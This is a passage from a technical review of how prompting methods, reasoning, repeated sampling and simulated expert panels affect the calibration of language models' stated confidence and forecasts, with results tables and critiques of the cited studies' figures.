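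On their own set of conversations, adding the reflection raised AUROC from 0.591 to 0.697 but also raised ECE from 0.169 to 0.301. The reverse happened with GPT-4 on GSM8K. The reflection probably made the model underconfident, because the other scores suggest that most of the ratings were right, which leaves little room for so much overconfidence. A correction based on how close the rival ratings were to the chosen one lowered ECE to 0.175 and raised AUROC to 0.740. Reflection can therefore produce confidence scores that rank the ratings usefully but are poorly calibrated, and calibration is easier to fix afterwards than ranking.

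Reasoning models already think at length without being told to, which might give them more to draw on when a prompt asks them to check their reasoning or certainty. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, March 2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Three prompts asked for an answer and a confidence together. One was a plain request, one told the model to verify its reasoning first, and an "epistemic" one told it to reflect on how certain it was. Three others had the model read its finished reasoning in a second pass and then rate the answer.

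| Request | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, science | AUROC, humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Verify the reasoning | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Reflect on certainty | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Second pass, plain | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Second pass, verify the steps | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Second pass, look for hedging | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

The extra instructions brought no general improvement. In mathematics, the plain request scored higher than the other two prompts that asked for an answer and a confidence together, but that lead is uncertain because a third of the score comes from a competition set with only 60 questions. In the main experiment, which used the epistemic prompt, the mathematics average had a standard error of 2.6 points. Del and colleagues report no calibration scores, so the instructions may have changed the level of confidence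 without changing how answers ranked by confidence.

Looking for hedges in the reasoning did worst in every subject. One possible reason appears in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which examined 15,282 written solutions from 15 models. Training models to think at length made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgements were often either unrelated to whether the answer was right or more common when it was wrong. The second pattern would still help to spot errors, but where there is no relation, a judge that counts hedges is mostly measuring writing style.

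Checking can also change the answer, which makes any change in the confidence scores hard to interpret. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) avoids this with a two-stage prompt. A reasoning model first gives an answer and a confidence, then reviews its reasoning and may revise the confidence but not the answer. The prompt keeps the answer fixed partly because models tend to waver between answers when asked again about something they don't know.

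### Better calibration from reasoning

The strongest evidence in favor of reasoning comes from Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same foundations, using six datasets. Every model received the same instructions to solve the problem, reason about its confidence and choose one of ten labeled ranges. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. (The tables print identical scores for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3, so one set is probably a copying error.)

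Higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole result. On NonambigQA, a set of short factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than the ordinary GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Reasoning models have had extra training, so this comparison alone can't show what a prompt could do. Yoon and colleagues therefore gave ordinary models three examples of a reasoning model's working and asked them to imitate it. The table shows results on TriviaQA without and with this style of reasoning.

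| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.709 → 0.709 | 0.135 → 0.091 | 0.714 → 0.784 |
| GLM-4 32B | 0.783 → 0.800 | 0.150 → 0.029 | 0.631 → 0.796 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 0.728 → 0.708 | 0.118 → 0.096 | 0.712 → 0.798 |

Calibration and discrimination both improved while accuracy barely changed. Chain of thought did not produce this result for GPT-3.5. The ordinary models had also reasoned step by step before they saw the examples, so the kind of reasoning seems to matter more than whether a model reasons at all.

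To find out which parts of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit the reasoning of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and then asked that model again for its answer and confidence. With the original reasoning, the model's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.042. Removing the passage in which it assessed its own confidence raised ECE only to 0.063. Removing hedges such as "maybe" raised ECE to 0.109, although AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. Removing the alternatives and changes of direction, which left only the steps supporting the final answer, raised ECE to 0.161, slightly worse than with no reasoning.

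That last edit left the model with a one-sided case for its answer, so high confidence is a fairly natural response. The result still matters for prompt design because thinking about rival answers helped calibration much more than thinking about confidence did. This fits the experiment by Del and colleagues, in which the epistemic instruction performed poorly.

Even when calibration improves, models remain quite overconfident. The reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues studied rarely gave a confidence below 55%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three smaller models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies to mathematics problems, and that their confidence clustered at high values even when their answers were wrong.

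### Longer reasoning and overconfidence

The evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning helps further. Yoon and colleagues forced reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait," at the end of their working, and found no reliable improvement. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that larger reasoning budgets consistently worsened calibration when models judged how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Recent reasoning models got 48.7% of these judgments right, while a system that could search for evidence got 89.3%.

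*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, June 2026) reports a similar effect, but its data suggest the opposite. The study gave Llama 3.1 8B 47 trick questions with four instructions, from answering directly to trying several approaches and checking the work. Accuracy rose from 46.1% with no reasoning to 73.9% with the most, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy halved, from 49 points to 24.5. Hiremath and Hiremath nonetheless argue that a model can lock in an early guess and then write text that supports it, so that confidence rises without accuracy.

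The reported ECE values, between 0.015 and 0.104, can't have been computed from the same answers as the average confidence and accuracy, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between those averages, which was at least 0.245 throughout. Also, only 42% of replies in the study were usable, and Llama 3.1 8B is an ordinary model that received its "budget" as a written instruction. The experiment therefore gives little support for the claim that longer reasoning causes overconfidence, although the proposed mechanism is plausible.

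The apparently conflicting results fit together if one separates the effects of reasoning on confidence and accuracy. The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so

$$\Delta\text{gap}=\Delta\text{confidence}-\Delta\text{accuracy}$$

For Llama, confidence rose by about 3 points and accuracy by 28, so the gap between them shrank by about 25. On questions where reasoning can't raise accuracy, any increase in confidence widens the gap by the same amount. This probably happened with the expert judgments, because a model that hasn't learned what climate scientists concluded can't work it out by reasoning longer. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning before a multiple-choice answer raised confidence, especially when the answer was wrong. On questions that need little reasoning, such as history, accuracy hardly changed and often fell.

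Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on factual questions with little change in accuracy, so the subject alone doesn't determine whether reasoning helps. In their results, the reasoning must have lowered confidence or moved it from wrong answers to right ones. Whether that happens seems to depend on what the model writes. In the Olympics example, reasoning that mentions the plan to hold the Games in Chicago gives a reason for lower confidence, while reasoning that lists three facts about the St. Louis World's Fair gives only reasons for higher confidence.

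Calibration also depends on a model's training and size. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, but small models trained to imitate another model's reasoning were often worse calibrated on factual questions. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on problems with several valid solutions. As the problems became more complex, models using short chains of thought stayed confident even though they found a much smaller share of the solutions, while models using long chains became less confident.

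Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is also a different test from letting one reasoning model think for longer. The first steps of reasoning may bring most of the benefit, and once a model has considered the main alternatives, further reasoning may only add support for its choice.

### The cost of a rigid format

A model may skip reasoning if the fixed layout of a structured prompt leaves no room for it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, August 2026) provides evidence of this. Its result on formats comes from eleven versions of one three-billion-parameter model, which Aggarwal had trained to decline unanswerable questions, and not from the 12 frontier models the paper also tests.

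The relevant questions, such as whether a market indicator was above a certain value, could be answered from data in the prompt. With a natural wording that invited reasoning, the eleven versions answered 88.9% to 98.6% of them correctly. When the prompt asked for nothing but a decision and a probability inside answer tags, they wrote no reasoning and accuracy fell to between 46.3% and 77.8%. Half of the correct answers were yes and half were no, so most versions did little better than guessing, with eight of the eleven scoring below 58%.

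When the seven versions trained with the main method were given the rigid format instead of the natural wording, their accuracy fell from 95.8% to 57.2%, but their average stated confidence fell only from about 90% to 84.0%. The training examples contained only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no. The model sometimes gave values in between, such as 60% or 70%, but Aggarwal thinks its numbers stayed anchored near the two it was trained on. The size of the overconfidence may therefore be peculiar to this model.

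The tags may not account for the whole drop in accuracy. The rigid prompt also offered a search tool, and Aggarwal acknowledges that the experiments don't fully separate the format from the set of questions. Still, the same model reasoned in all 288 replies to the natural wording and in none of the 288 replies to the rigid one, and there is no other obvious reason why simple comparisons of numbers should become so much harder. Larger models, and models that reason before the visible reply begins, may be less sensitive to the format.

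One way to avoid the problem is to apply the strict format only to the confidence rating. The model first answers with as much reasoning as it needs. It then receives a second request containing the finished answer and gives a number in a fixed layout. The format of the second request can't make the answer worse, though it may still affect the rating.

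## Combining repeated answers and simulated panels

A single reply contains one answer and usually one confidence number, and both depend partly on chance. Some structured protocols therefore call a model several times and compute confidence from all the replies. The calls may repeat one prompt, vary its wording, or assign the model a different role each time to simulate a panel of experts. Every call costs money and takes time, so a protocol should be compared with other uses of the same number of calls.

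### Three formulas for combining replies

Suppose a model answers the Olympics question five times. It answers St. Louis three times, with stated confidences of 95%, 90% and 90%, and Chicago twice, at 60% and 65%. Xiong and colleagues define three ways to get a single confidence from repeated answers.

Plain agreement ignores the stated numbers and counts matching answers. For $M$ replies with answers $a_i$, the confidence in answer $a$ is

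$$C_{\text{agree}}(a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$$

St. Louis gets 3/5, or 0.60. Confidence-weighted agreement counts each reply in proportion to its stated confidence $c_i$:

$$C_{\text{weighted}}(a)=\frac{\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]\,c_i}{\sum_{i}c_i}$$

St. Louis now gets 275/400, or 0.69. Dividing by the total cancels any exaggeration that all the replies share, so halving all five numbers would still give 0.69. The drawback is that the formula gives a confidence of 1 whenever all the replies agree, even if all five are "St. Louis, 40%."

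Pair-Rank combines several top-k lists and uses only the order of the guesses. It assumes that each answer has an underlying probability $P$, and that a list places answer $u$ above answer $v$ with probability $P(u)/(P(u)+P(v))$. A program then finds the probabilities that best fit all the lists by minimizing

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{u,v}\mathbf{1}[u\succ_i v]\,\log\frac{P(u)}{P(u)+P(v)}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_u P(u)=1$$

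where $u\succ_i v$ means that list $i$ places $u$ above $v$. Because the lower places count too, Pair-Rank can overrule a majority. Suppose three lists read St. Louis, Chicago, London, and two read Chicago, London, St. Louis. The best fit is 0.51 for Chicago, 0.38 for St. Louis and 0.11 for London, although most lists put St. Louis first.

Xiong and colleagues compared the formulas on GPT-4 across six datasets. Each formula used five top-k lists per question, so all three needed the same number of calls. Pair-Rank had the lowest average ECE, at 0.069, compared with 0.120 for plain agreement and about 0.115 for weighted agreement. (The last figure is the average of the paper's six results, but the paper prints 0.148.) Average AUROC was about 0.67 for all three. Weighted agreement had the highest AUROC on five datasets but only 0.41, worse than chance, on the school mathematics of GSM8K. Without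 GSM8K, it averaged 0.72, compared with 0.63 for plain agreement and 0.65 for Pair-Rank.

### Five calls compared with one

In another test, Xiong and colleagues compared single replies with sets of five on GPT-3.5. They obtained the sets by repeating a chain-of-thought prompt, paraphrasing the question, or adding misleading hints such as "I vaguely remember the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. The reasoning behind the hints is that a model should keep a well-founded answer despite them. The table shows averages over five datasets.

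| Protocol | Calls | Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 | Stated number | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Top-k prompt | 1 | Stated number | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Chain of thought, repeated | 5 | Agreement | 0.187 | 0.730 |
| Paraphrased questions | 5 | Agreement | 0.243 | 0.692 |
| Misleading hints | 5 | Agreement | 0.173 | 0.696 |

Repeating the prompt improved discrimination most on GSM8K, where AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927. On StrategyQA's common-sense questions, it rose only from 0.598 to 0.608. Wrong calculations tend to give varied answers, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so repeated errors look like agreement.

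The table can't show how much of the gain comes from repetition, because the source of confidence changes along with the number of calls. Averaging the confidence stated in five replies would be a closer comparison with a single stated confidence, and would take as many calls as measuring agreement.

The single top-k prompt was about as well calibrated as agreement over five replies, but its answers were less accurate. Its average accuracy was about 45%, compared with 67% for one chain-of-thought reply. On GSM8K it was right only 23% of the time, so it would be of little use on mathematics to someone who needs good answers as well as calibrated confidence.

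Xiong and colleagues also varied the number of replies from 1 to 13, using misleading hints. AUROC rose with more replies, but each additional reply helped less. The best number for calibration depended on the dataset, and about four replies worked well for business ethics. More replies don't help when the model repeats the same mistake.

### Cautious and confident prompts

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) varies the instructions about confidence instead of repeating one prompt. It uses five prompts, labeled very cautious, cautious, neutral, confident and very confident. The cautious prompt tells the model to avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence. The very cautious prompt also tells it to give low confidence on almost every answer.

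SteerConf multiplies the average stated confidence $\mu$ by two measures of consistency. The first, $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$, is the share of replies that give the most common answer. The second falls as the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the stated confidences rises:

$$c=\mu\cdot\kappa_{\text{ans}}\cdot\kappa_{\text{conf}},\qquad \kappa_{\text{conf}}=\frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

Suppose the two cautious prompts produce "Chicago, 60%" and "Chicago, 65%", and the other three produce the St. Louis replies. The average is 0.80, the share is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.145, so the result is 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.85, or 0.41, well below the 0.60 from plain agreement. Since neither consistency measure can exceed 1, the result never exceeds the average confidence, which is useful when a model is overconfident.

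SteerConf's method for choosing an answer is less sensible. It compares $c$ with the range of stated confidences and takes the answer from a corresponding prompt. If $c$ is far enough below the lowest stated confidence, as it is here, the answer comes from the very cautious prompt. SteerConf would therefore report Chicago at 41%, even though most replies gave St. Louis and the 41% is partly based on St. Louis's share of the votes.

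This rule lowers accuracy. Across seven datasets, GPT-3.5 was right 64.9% of the time with one chain-of-thought reply and 61.4% with SteerConf. A version of SteerConf that chose the most common answer was right 66.8% of the time, with nearly the same ECE (0.129 against 0.126) but a lower AUROC (0.721 against 0.751). The original rule's higher AUROC may come partly from its mistakes. If it switches to a worse answer mainly when confidence is low, it adds wrong answers at low confidence, which raises AUROC.

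Zhou, Jin and colleagues also compared SteerConf with agreement over five ordinary replies. On Llama 3 70B, SteerConf had an average ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.745 over five datasets, compared with 0.139 and 0.652 for agreement. Agreement was no better calibrated than the confidence stated in a single reply, which had an ECE of 0.122, but it ranked answers better. The comparison on GPT-3.5 is less reliable because its figures for the competing methods are identical to those Xiong and colleagues had published, while SteerConf's come from a new run. In that run, the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt had twice the earlier ECE on GSM8K.

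The effects of the five prompts also differ less than their names suggest. On GPT-3.5, the very cautious prompt lowered average confidence by 15 to 26 points, while the very confident prompt raised it by 5 points at most. The cautious and confident prompts each changed it by less than 2 points on every dataset, and the confident prompt slightly lowered it. Xiong and colleagues similarly found that "You are a cautious GPT" and "You are a confident GPT" produced nearly the same results.

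On an object-counting task, the very cautious prompt alone improved both calibration and discrimination. Answers with 100% confidence were right about half the time with the neutral prompt and about 90% of the time with the very cautious one. At least on that task, then, a strong instruction can do more than lower every confidence score equally. Applying the SteerConf formula to five replies from the neutral prompt could show whether the other prompts matter.

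### Learning how much each reply should count

SteerConf's formula is fixed in advance. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, use the same five prompts but learn from marked answers how to combine the replies. Their method first corrects each stated confidence with an S-shaped curve, which has a separate adjustment for each prompt. It then adds up the evidence for each answer, and for the possibility that none of the answers is right:

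$$\alpha(a)=\frac{\eta}{K+1}+\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}w_i\tilde c_i,\qquad \alpha(\varnothing)=\frac{\eta}{K+1}+\beta_0+\gamma\sum_i w_i(1-\tilde c_i)$$

Here $K$ is the number of different answers, $\tilde c_i$ is the corrected confidence and $w_i$ is the weight of the prompt. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for "none of these", and $\eta$, $\beta_0$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the marked answers. Dividing each $\alpha$ by their total gives a probability. (The name comes from the Dirichlet distribution, a standard model of uncertainty about a set of probabilities.)

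For the Olympics replies, suppose the stated numbers need no correction, every weight is 1, $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are 1, and $\beta_0$ is 0. St. Louis gets 0.33 + 2.75, Chicago gets 0.33 + 1.25, and "none of these" gets 0.33 + 1.00, because the five replies fall short of full confidence by a total of 1.00. The probabilities are 0.51, 0.26 and 0.22. A last step fits another S-shaped curve that maps the winning probability to actual accuracy.

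Xu and colleagues tested the method on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters and three sets of school mathematics problems, one of which used difficult numbers. The table gives their results averaged over the nine combinations of model and problem set.

| Method | Calls | Uses marked answers | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 1 | No | 0.599 | 0.373 | 0.597 |
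| Agreement, neutral prompt | 5 | No | 0.667 | 0.130 | 0.778 |
| Average stated confidence | 5 | No | 0.671 | 0.112 | 0.817 |
| SteerConf | 5 | No | 0.603 | 0.092 | 0.846 |
| Counted answers, then correction | 5 | Yes | 0.665 | 0.038 | 0.817 |
| DirEAG | 5 | Yes | 0.669 | 0.039 | 0.827 |

Every five-call method does much better than the first row, but the differences between methods that use the same number of calls are much smaller. Among the five-call methods, averaging the stated confidences does slightly better than agreement, and SteerConf again has the best discrimination but the least accurate answers.

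DirEAG's ECE is less than half of SteerConf's, but this comparison isn't fair either, because only DirEAG learned from marked answers. The fifth row shows a version that counts answers instead of using the stated numbers, with a learned weight for each prompt and the same final correction. Its average ECE is as low as DirEAG's, and it was better calibrated in four of the nine combinations. Without the final correction, DirEAG's ECE on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 7B was 0.428 instead of 0.028.

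The stated numbers improve the ranking a little, mostly on the harder problems, where they raised Gemma 2 9B's AUROC from 0.784 to 0.827. But someone with a few hundred marked answers could get most of DirEAG's benefit by counting replies and fitting a curve.

### Methods made for human experts

Checking for agreement works when replies can match exactly. For an unknown quantity, such as next century's sea level, experts will give different numbers even when they broadly agree, so the useful result is a range or a full probability distribution. Researchers developed several methods for collecting such judgments from people, and some have since used them with language models.

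In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a facilitator leads a group of experts to a shared distribution. In one version, each expert places chips in bins. If the question is a city's average December temperature and an expert puts 10 of 20 chips in the bin from 0 to 5 °C, that range gets a probability of 50%. In another version, each expert gives quantiles. The expert first names a value that the true one is equally likely to be above or below, then splits each half in the same way.

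The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces open discussion with anonymous rounds. Each expert separately gives estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates a summary without names, and the experts revise their estimates. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the group.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Hemming and colleagues used for the Great Barrier Reef forecasts, lets experts talk to each other between rounds, unlike Delphi. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how AI could change the risk of cyberattacks. For each question, experts give a best guess, lower and upper limits, and their confidence that the truth lies between those limits. The organizers can then adjust for experts who give narrow ranges with modest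 confidence.

Cooke's method deals with how to combine the experts. They first answer test questions to which the organizers know the answers. Each expert $e$ gets a calibration score $C_e$ for how well their ranges match the truth, and an information score $I_e$ that is higher for narrower ranges. The final distribution is a weighted average:

$$p(x)=\sum_e w_e\,p_e(x),\qquad w_e\propto C_e\,I_e$$

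An expert who gives narrow ranges that usually miss the truth therefore gets little weight. An equal-weight version skips the scores.

An early test with language models used single requests instead of panels. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) asked models for distributions of typical effect sizes in psychology, which six human researchers had estimated in an earlier study. They prompted the models to act as an expert, a non-expert or a conference of experts, with or without the SHELF procedure. The wording had some effect, but the choice of model mattered more. GPT-4 centered its distributions near 0.5, while most other models centered theirs at 0.2 to 0.25. Naming a different branch of psychology made no noticeable difference.

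Selby and colleagues also measured how much information the distributions implied. For a proportion, a common choice is the beta distribution, whose two parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act roughly like counts of successes and failures, so $\alpha+\beta$ is the number of observations the estimate represents. Mistral 7B sometimes gave an $\alpha$ of 1,000 or more, which implies over a thousand observations. In a separate test on December weather in 25 cities, many of the models' distributions matched the records so poorly that a simple statistical model outperformed them with almost no data.

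Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used a full Delphi panel instead of single requests. They simulated 50 experts with GPT-4o mini and divided 40 roles among them, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel estimated the probability of an event over up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The stopping rule measures only agreement, which is weak evidence of accuracy when all 50 experts are the same model.

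### Scalable Delphi

*Scalable Delphi* is a more thorough test of the idea. Its panels usually have five members, each with a role such as malware analyst or threat intelligence analyst. Members receive a briefing and separately give an estimate, a plausible range and their reasons. Another model call summarizes the replies without attribution, and the members then revise their answers. A program combines the final estimates using the mean, the median or Cooke's equal-weight average.

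Most risks of this kind have no known true value, so the experiments began with quantities whose true values are known. Various AI agents have published success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The panel saw descriptions of the agents and all the success rates except one, which it had to estimate. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Estimate | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
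|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the other agents | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.1 panel | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 panel | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick panel | 7.3 | 10.8 | 6.0 |

The GPT-5.1 and Claude panels' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Memory probably doesn't explain this, because when asked to recall the Cybench results without being given the other agents' scores, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points on average and Claude by 13.4.

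Information about the agents was essential. Hiding the names of agents and benchmarks lowered the correlation to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym for the two models. A panel that guesses near the average should produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores.

These tests used only one round, so feedback and revision did not contribute to the good results. The baselines in the table are simple averages of other agents' scores. Comparing the results with them shows that the models used the briefing well, but not that five replies are better than one. The panel members' plausible ranges were less reliable than their estimates, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

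### What roles and rounds add

*Scalable Delphi* also used simulated panels to repeat published studies of human experts. One study had asked two human panels how likely attackers were to develop malware successfully with help from increasingly capable AI models. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel was within 5.0 points of one of the human panels, and Claude's was within 12.8.

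Replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average estimate by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude, so the specialist roles had little influence on the average. Which set of roles was more accurate is unknown because the true values are unknown.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of role. In a study of ransomware attacks, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the members saw the summary, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models stayed at 4.4. A second round can therefore make a panel look nearly unanimous even though another model would give a different estimate. When asked how many criminal groups would attack with help from the most capable AI, GPT-5.1's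 panel settled on 27 and Claude's on 175, compared with a human median of 30.

Disagreement between models, or between first-round estimates, is therefore a better sign of uncertainty than the spread of final-round estimates. Using several models could make a simulated panel more like a human one, whose members bring different knowledge.

The ransomware study also shows how a second round can make an estimate worse. The briefing gave an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who paid, and a payment rate of 30%. The question was meant to be about the average among those who paid, but four of the five members of each panel started from the average over all victims, about $165,000. In Claude's panel, the summary described the estimate from the one member with the intended reading as notably higher than the rest. That member cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it had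 been an outlier. The corresponding member of GPT-5.1's panel kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others had interpreted the question differently.

The experimenters fixed the problem by rewording the question, not by adding rounds. When they specified that the ransom was conditional on payment, all ten members' first estimates for the least capable AI were within 6% of $550,000.

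## Forecasts, belief updating and decisions

When a model answers a question with "St. Louis" and a confidence of 70%, a prompt can improve its calibration just by leading it to better answers. A forecast has no answer separate from the probability. For example, a model asked whether a hurricane will reach Florida before December might reply only "20%".

### Scoring a forecast

The prompt does not affect whether an event happens, so the Brier score can directly compare the probabilities that two prompts elicit for the same events. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is a useful benchmark.

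A prompt can still improve the score without helping the model tell likely events from unlikely ones. Lowering every forecast by $\delta$ changes the Brier score by

$$\delta^2-2\delta(\bar p-\bar y)$$

where $\bar p$ is the original average forecast and $\bar y$ is the share of events that happened. If a model generally expects too much to happen, any prompt that makes it a little more skeptical will help.

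The questions must also resolve after the model's training data ends. Otherwise the training data may include the outcome, and a prompt that improves recall would look like one that improves forecasting. Some researchers instead instruct the model not to use later knowledge. An example prompt in *Fake Date Tests* (2026) forbids the use of any knowledge from after May 15, 2002. But an instruction doesn't remove that knowledge from the model, so an accurate forecast could still come from recall.

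A model's training data can include a study's findings even if the study was published after the data ended. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested models on experiments whose results were published after the models' training data ended, and excluded those whose findings had appeared earlier in seminar abstracts, slides or press coverage. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), a benchmark from a public forecasting platform, avoids the problem by asking about events that are still undecided.

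### Thirty-eight forecasting prompts

The broadest test of forecasting prompts comes from Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as elections, weather and share prices. All the questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. The baseline prompt was a bare request for a probability from 0% to 100%, in the format "Forecast: X%". Each of the other 37 prompts added to this request or reworded it.

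The table shows a selection. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Prompt | Average forecast (%) | Average distance from 50% (points) | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45.3 | 13.4 | – |
| "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" | 42.7 | 15.2 | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | 42.8 | 15.9 | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | 43.5 | 17.2 | −0.011 |
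| Beware of overconfidence | 45.8 | 13.7 | 0.000 |
| Explanation of the Brier score | 45.3 | 14.8 | +0.006 |
| Start from a prior and update it with Bayes' rule | 47.6 | 19.9 | +0.030 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and select one | 47.0 | 17.5 | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, none of the 37 prompts improved the forecasts by a statistically significant amount, and the last two in the table made them significantly worse. A simpler analysis found small gains from the two prompts about similar events and from one that asked for a general principle first. The main analysis is more trustworthy because the simpler analysis treated every forecast as independent, even though the same 100 questions and four models were used throughout.

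The small gains may also come partly from lower forecasts overall. The three prompts with the largest estimated improvements in the table all had lower average forecasts than the baseline, and the two harmful ones had higher averages. If only 30% of the events happened, for example, lowering every baseline forecast by 2.6 points would improve the Brier score by 0.007. That is half the gain from the "100 similar cases" prompt, which lowered the average by the same amount.

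These results differ from those on factual questions, where structured prompts often improve calibration a great deal. One likely reason is that the baseline forecasts were already cautious, only 13.4 points from 50% on average, so there was less overconfidence to correct.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian prompt led models to imitate the form of Bayesian updating without the underlying reasoning. The prompt also asked for a new estimate after each piece of specific information, but the models had no news to consult, so they had to supply that information themselves. This may have moved their forecasts away from 50% without good reason. But extreme forecasts alone don't explain the harm, because step-by-step reasoning didn't make forecasts worse, even though it moved them almost as far from 50% as the "propose five answers" prompt did.

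One of the incentive prompts rewarded extreme forecasts regardless of their accuracy. It offered a $100 tip for a forecast of 0% or 100%, falling to nothing at 50%. Forecasts moved further from 50%, by 2.6 percentage points on average, but the Brier score didn't change significantly.

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Some prompts combined the most promising instructions from the first experiment, which gave them an advantage because those instructions had already seemed to help on the same questions. Others came from published papers or from prompt-writing tools offered by OpenAI and Anthropic. Again, none improved the forecasts significantly. One prompt, written by expert human forecasters, made them worse, raising the Brier score by 0.023. It told the model to think of two or three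 related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each were true, and then combine these estimates into a final forecast.

The experiments could easily have missed a small benefit. The standard error of each estimated change was about 0.005, and the correction for testing so many prompts meant that a change had to be larger to count as statistically significant. Even an improvement of 0.01 would have been useful, because the models' average scores in the first experiment were between 0.208 and 0.227, not far below the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

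### Prompts for newer forecasters

Newer models forecast much better, but there is still little evidence that elaborate prompts help them. Vivalt asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra, to predict the effects of economic programs from the researchers' published plans. In the main prompt, which was already structured, Vivalt asked for an average effect and a range of percentiles, and told the model to allow for chance variation in the study's sample. The models' 80% ranges contained the reported result about 80% of the time and were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

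Vivalt then tried one prompt that made the models consider a reference class of earlier studies and another that made them weigh a mixture of scenarios. Neither consistently improved accuracy. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the study plan was longer. This suggests that the information in a prompt may matter more than the procedure, although well-documented studies may also be easier to predict.

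Surveys of people who build forecasting bots give mixed evidence on structured prompting. After its Spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared builders' methods with their bots' results. Using explicit base rates had almost no correlation with performance (+0.02), and neither did self-criticism (−0.07). Scenario analysis (−0.10) and combining several forecasts (−0.19) had weak negative correlations, while checking similar questions or prediction markets had a positive one (+0.34). With about 41 bots and 33 features, none of these correlations was significant after correction, and builders who use one method may differ in many other ways. In its Fall 2025 survey, Metaculus had concluded that the software built around a model, which includes searches and other tools as well as prompts, makes a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models.

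AI forecasters are now roughly level with professionals. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### One estimate or five

A forecaster also has to revise probabilities as news arrives. In an example from *Hearsay or Fact?*, wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should then make rain less likely. Its experiments used similar everyday scenes, each with a statement about the scene, a new sentence that made the statement more likely and another that made it less likely. The model gave a probability for the statement without either new sentence and then, in separate requests, with each one.

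If $p_S$ is the probability after the strengthening sentence, $p_W$ the one after the weakening sentence and $p_0$ the one before either, the average movement in the right direction is

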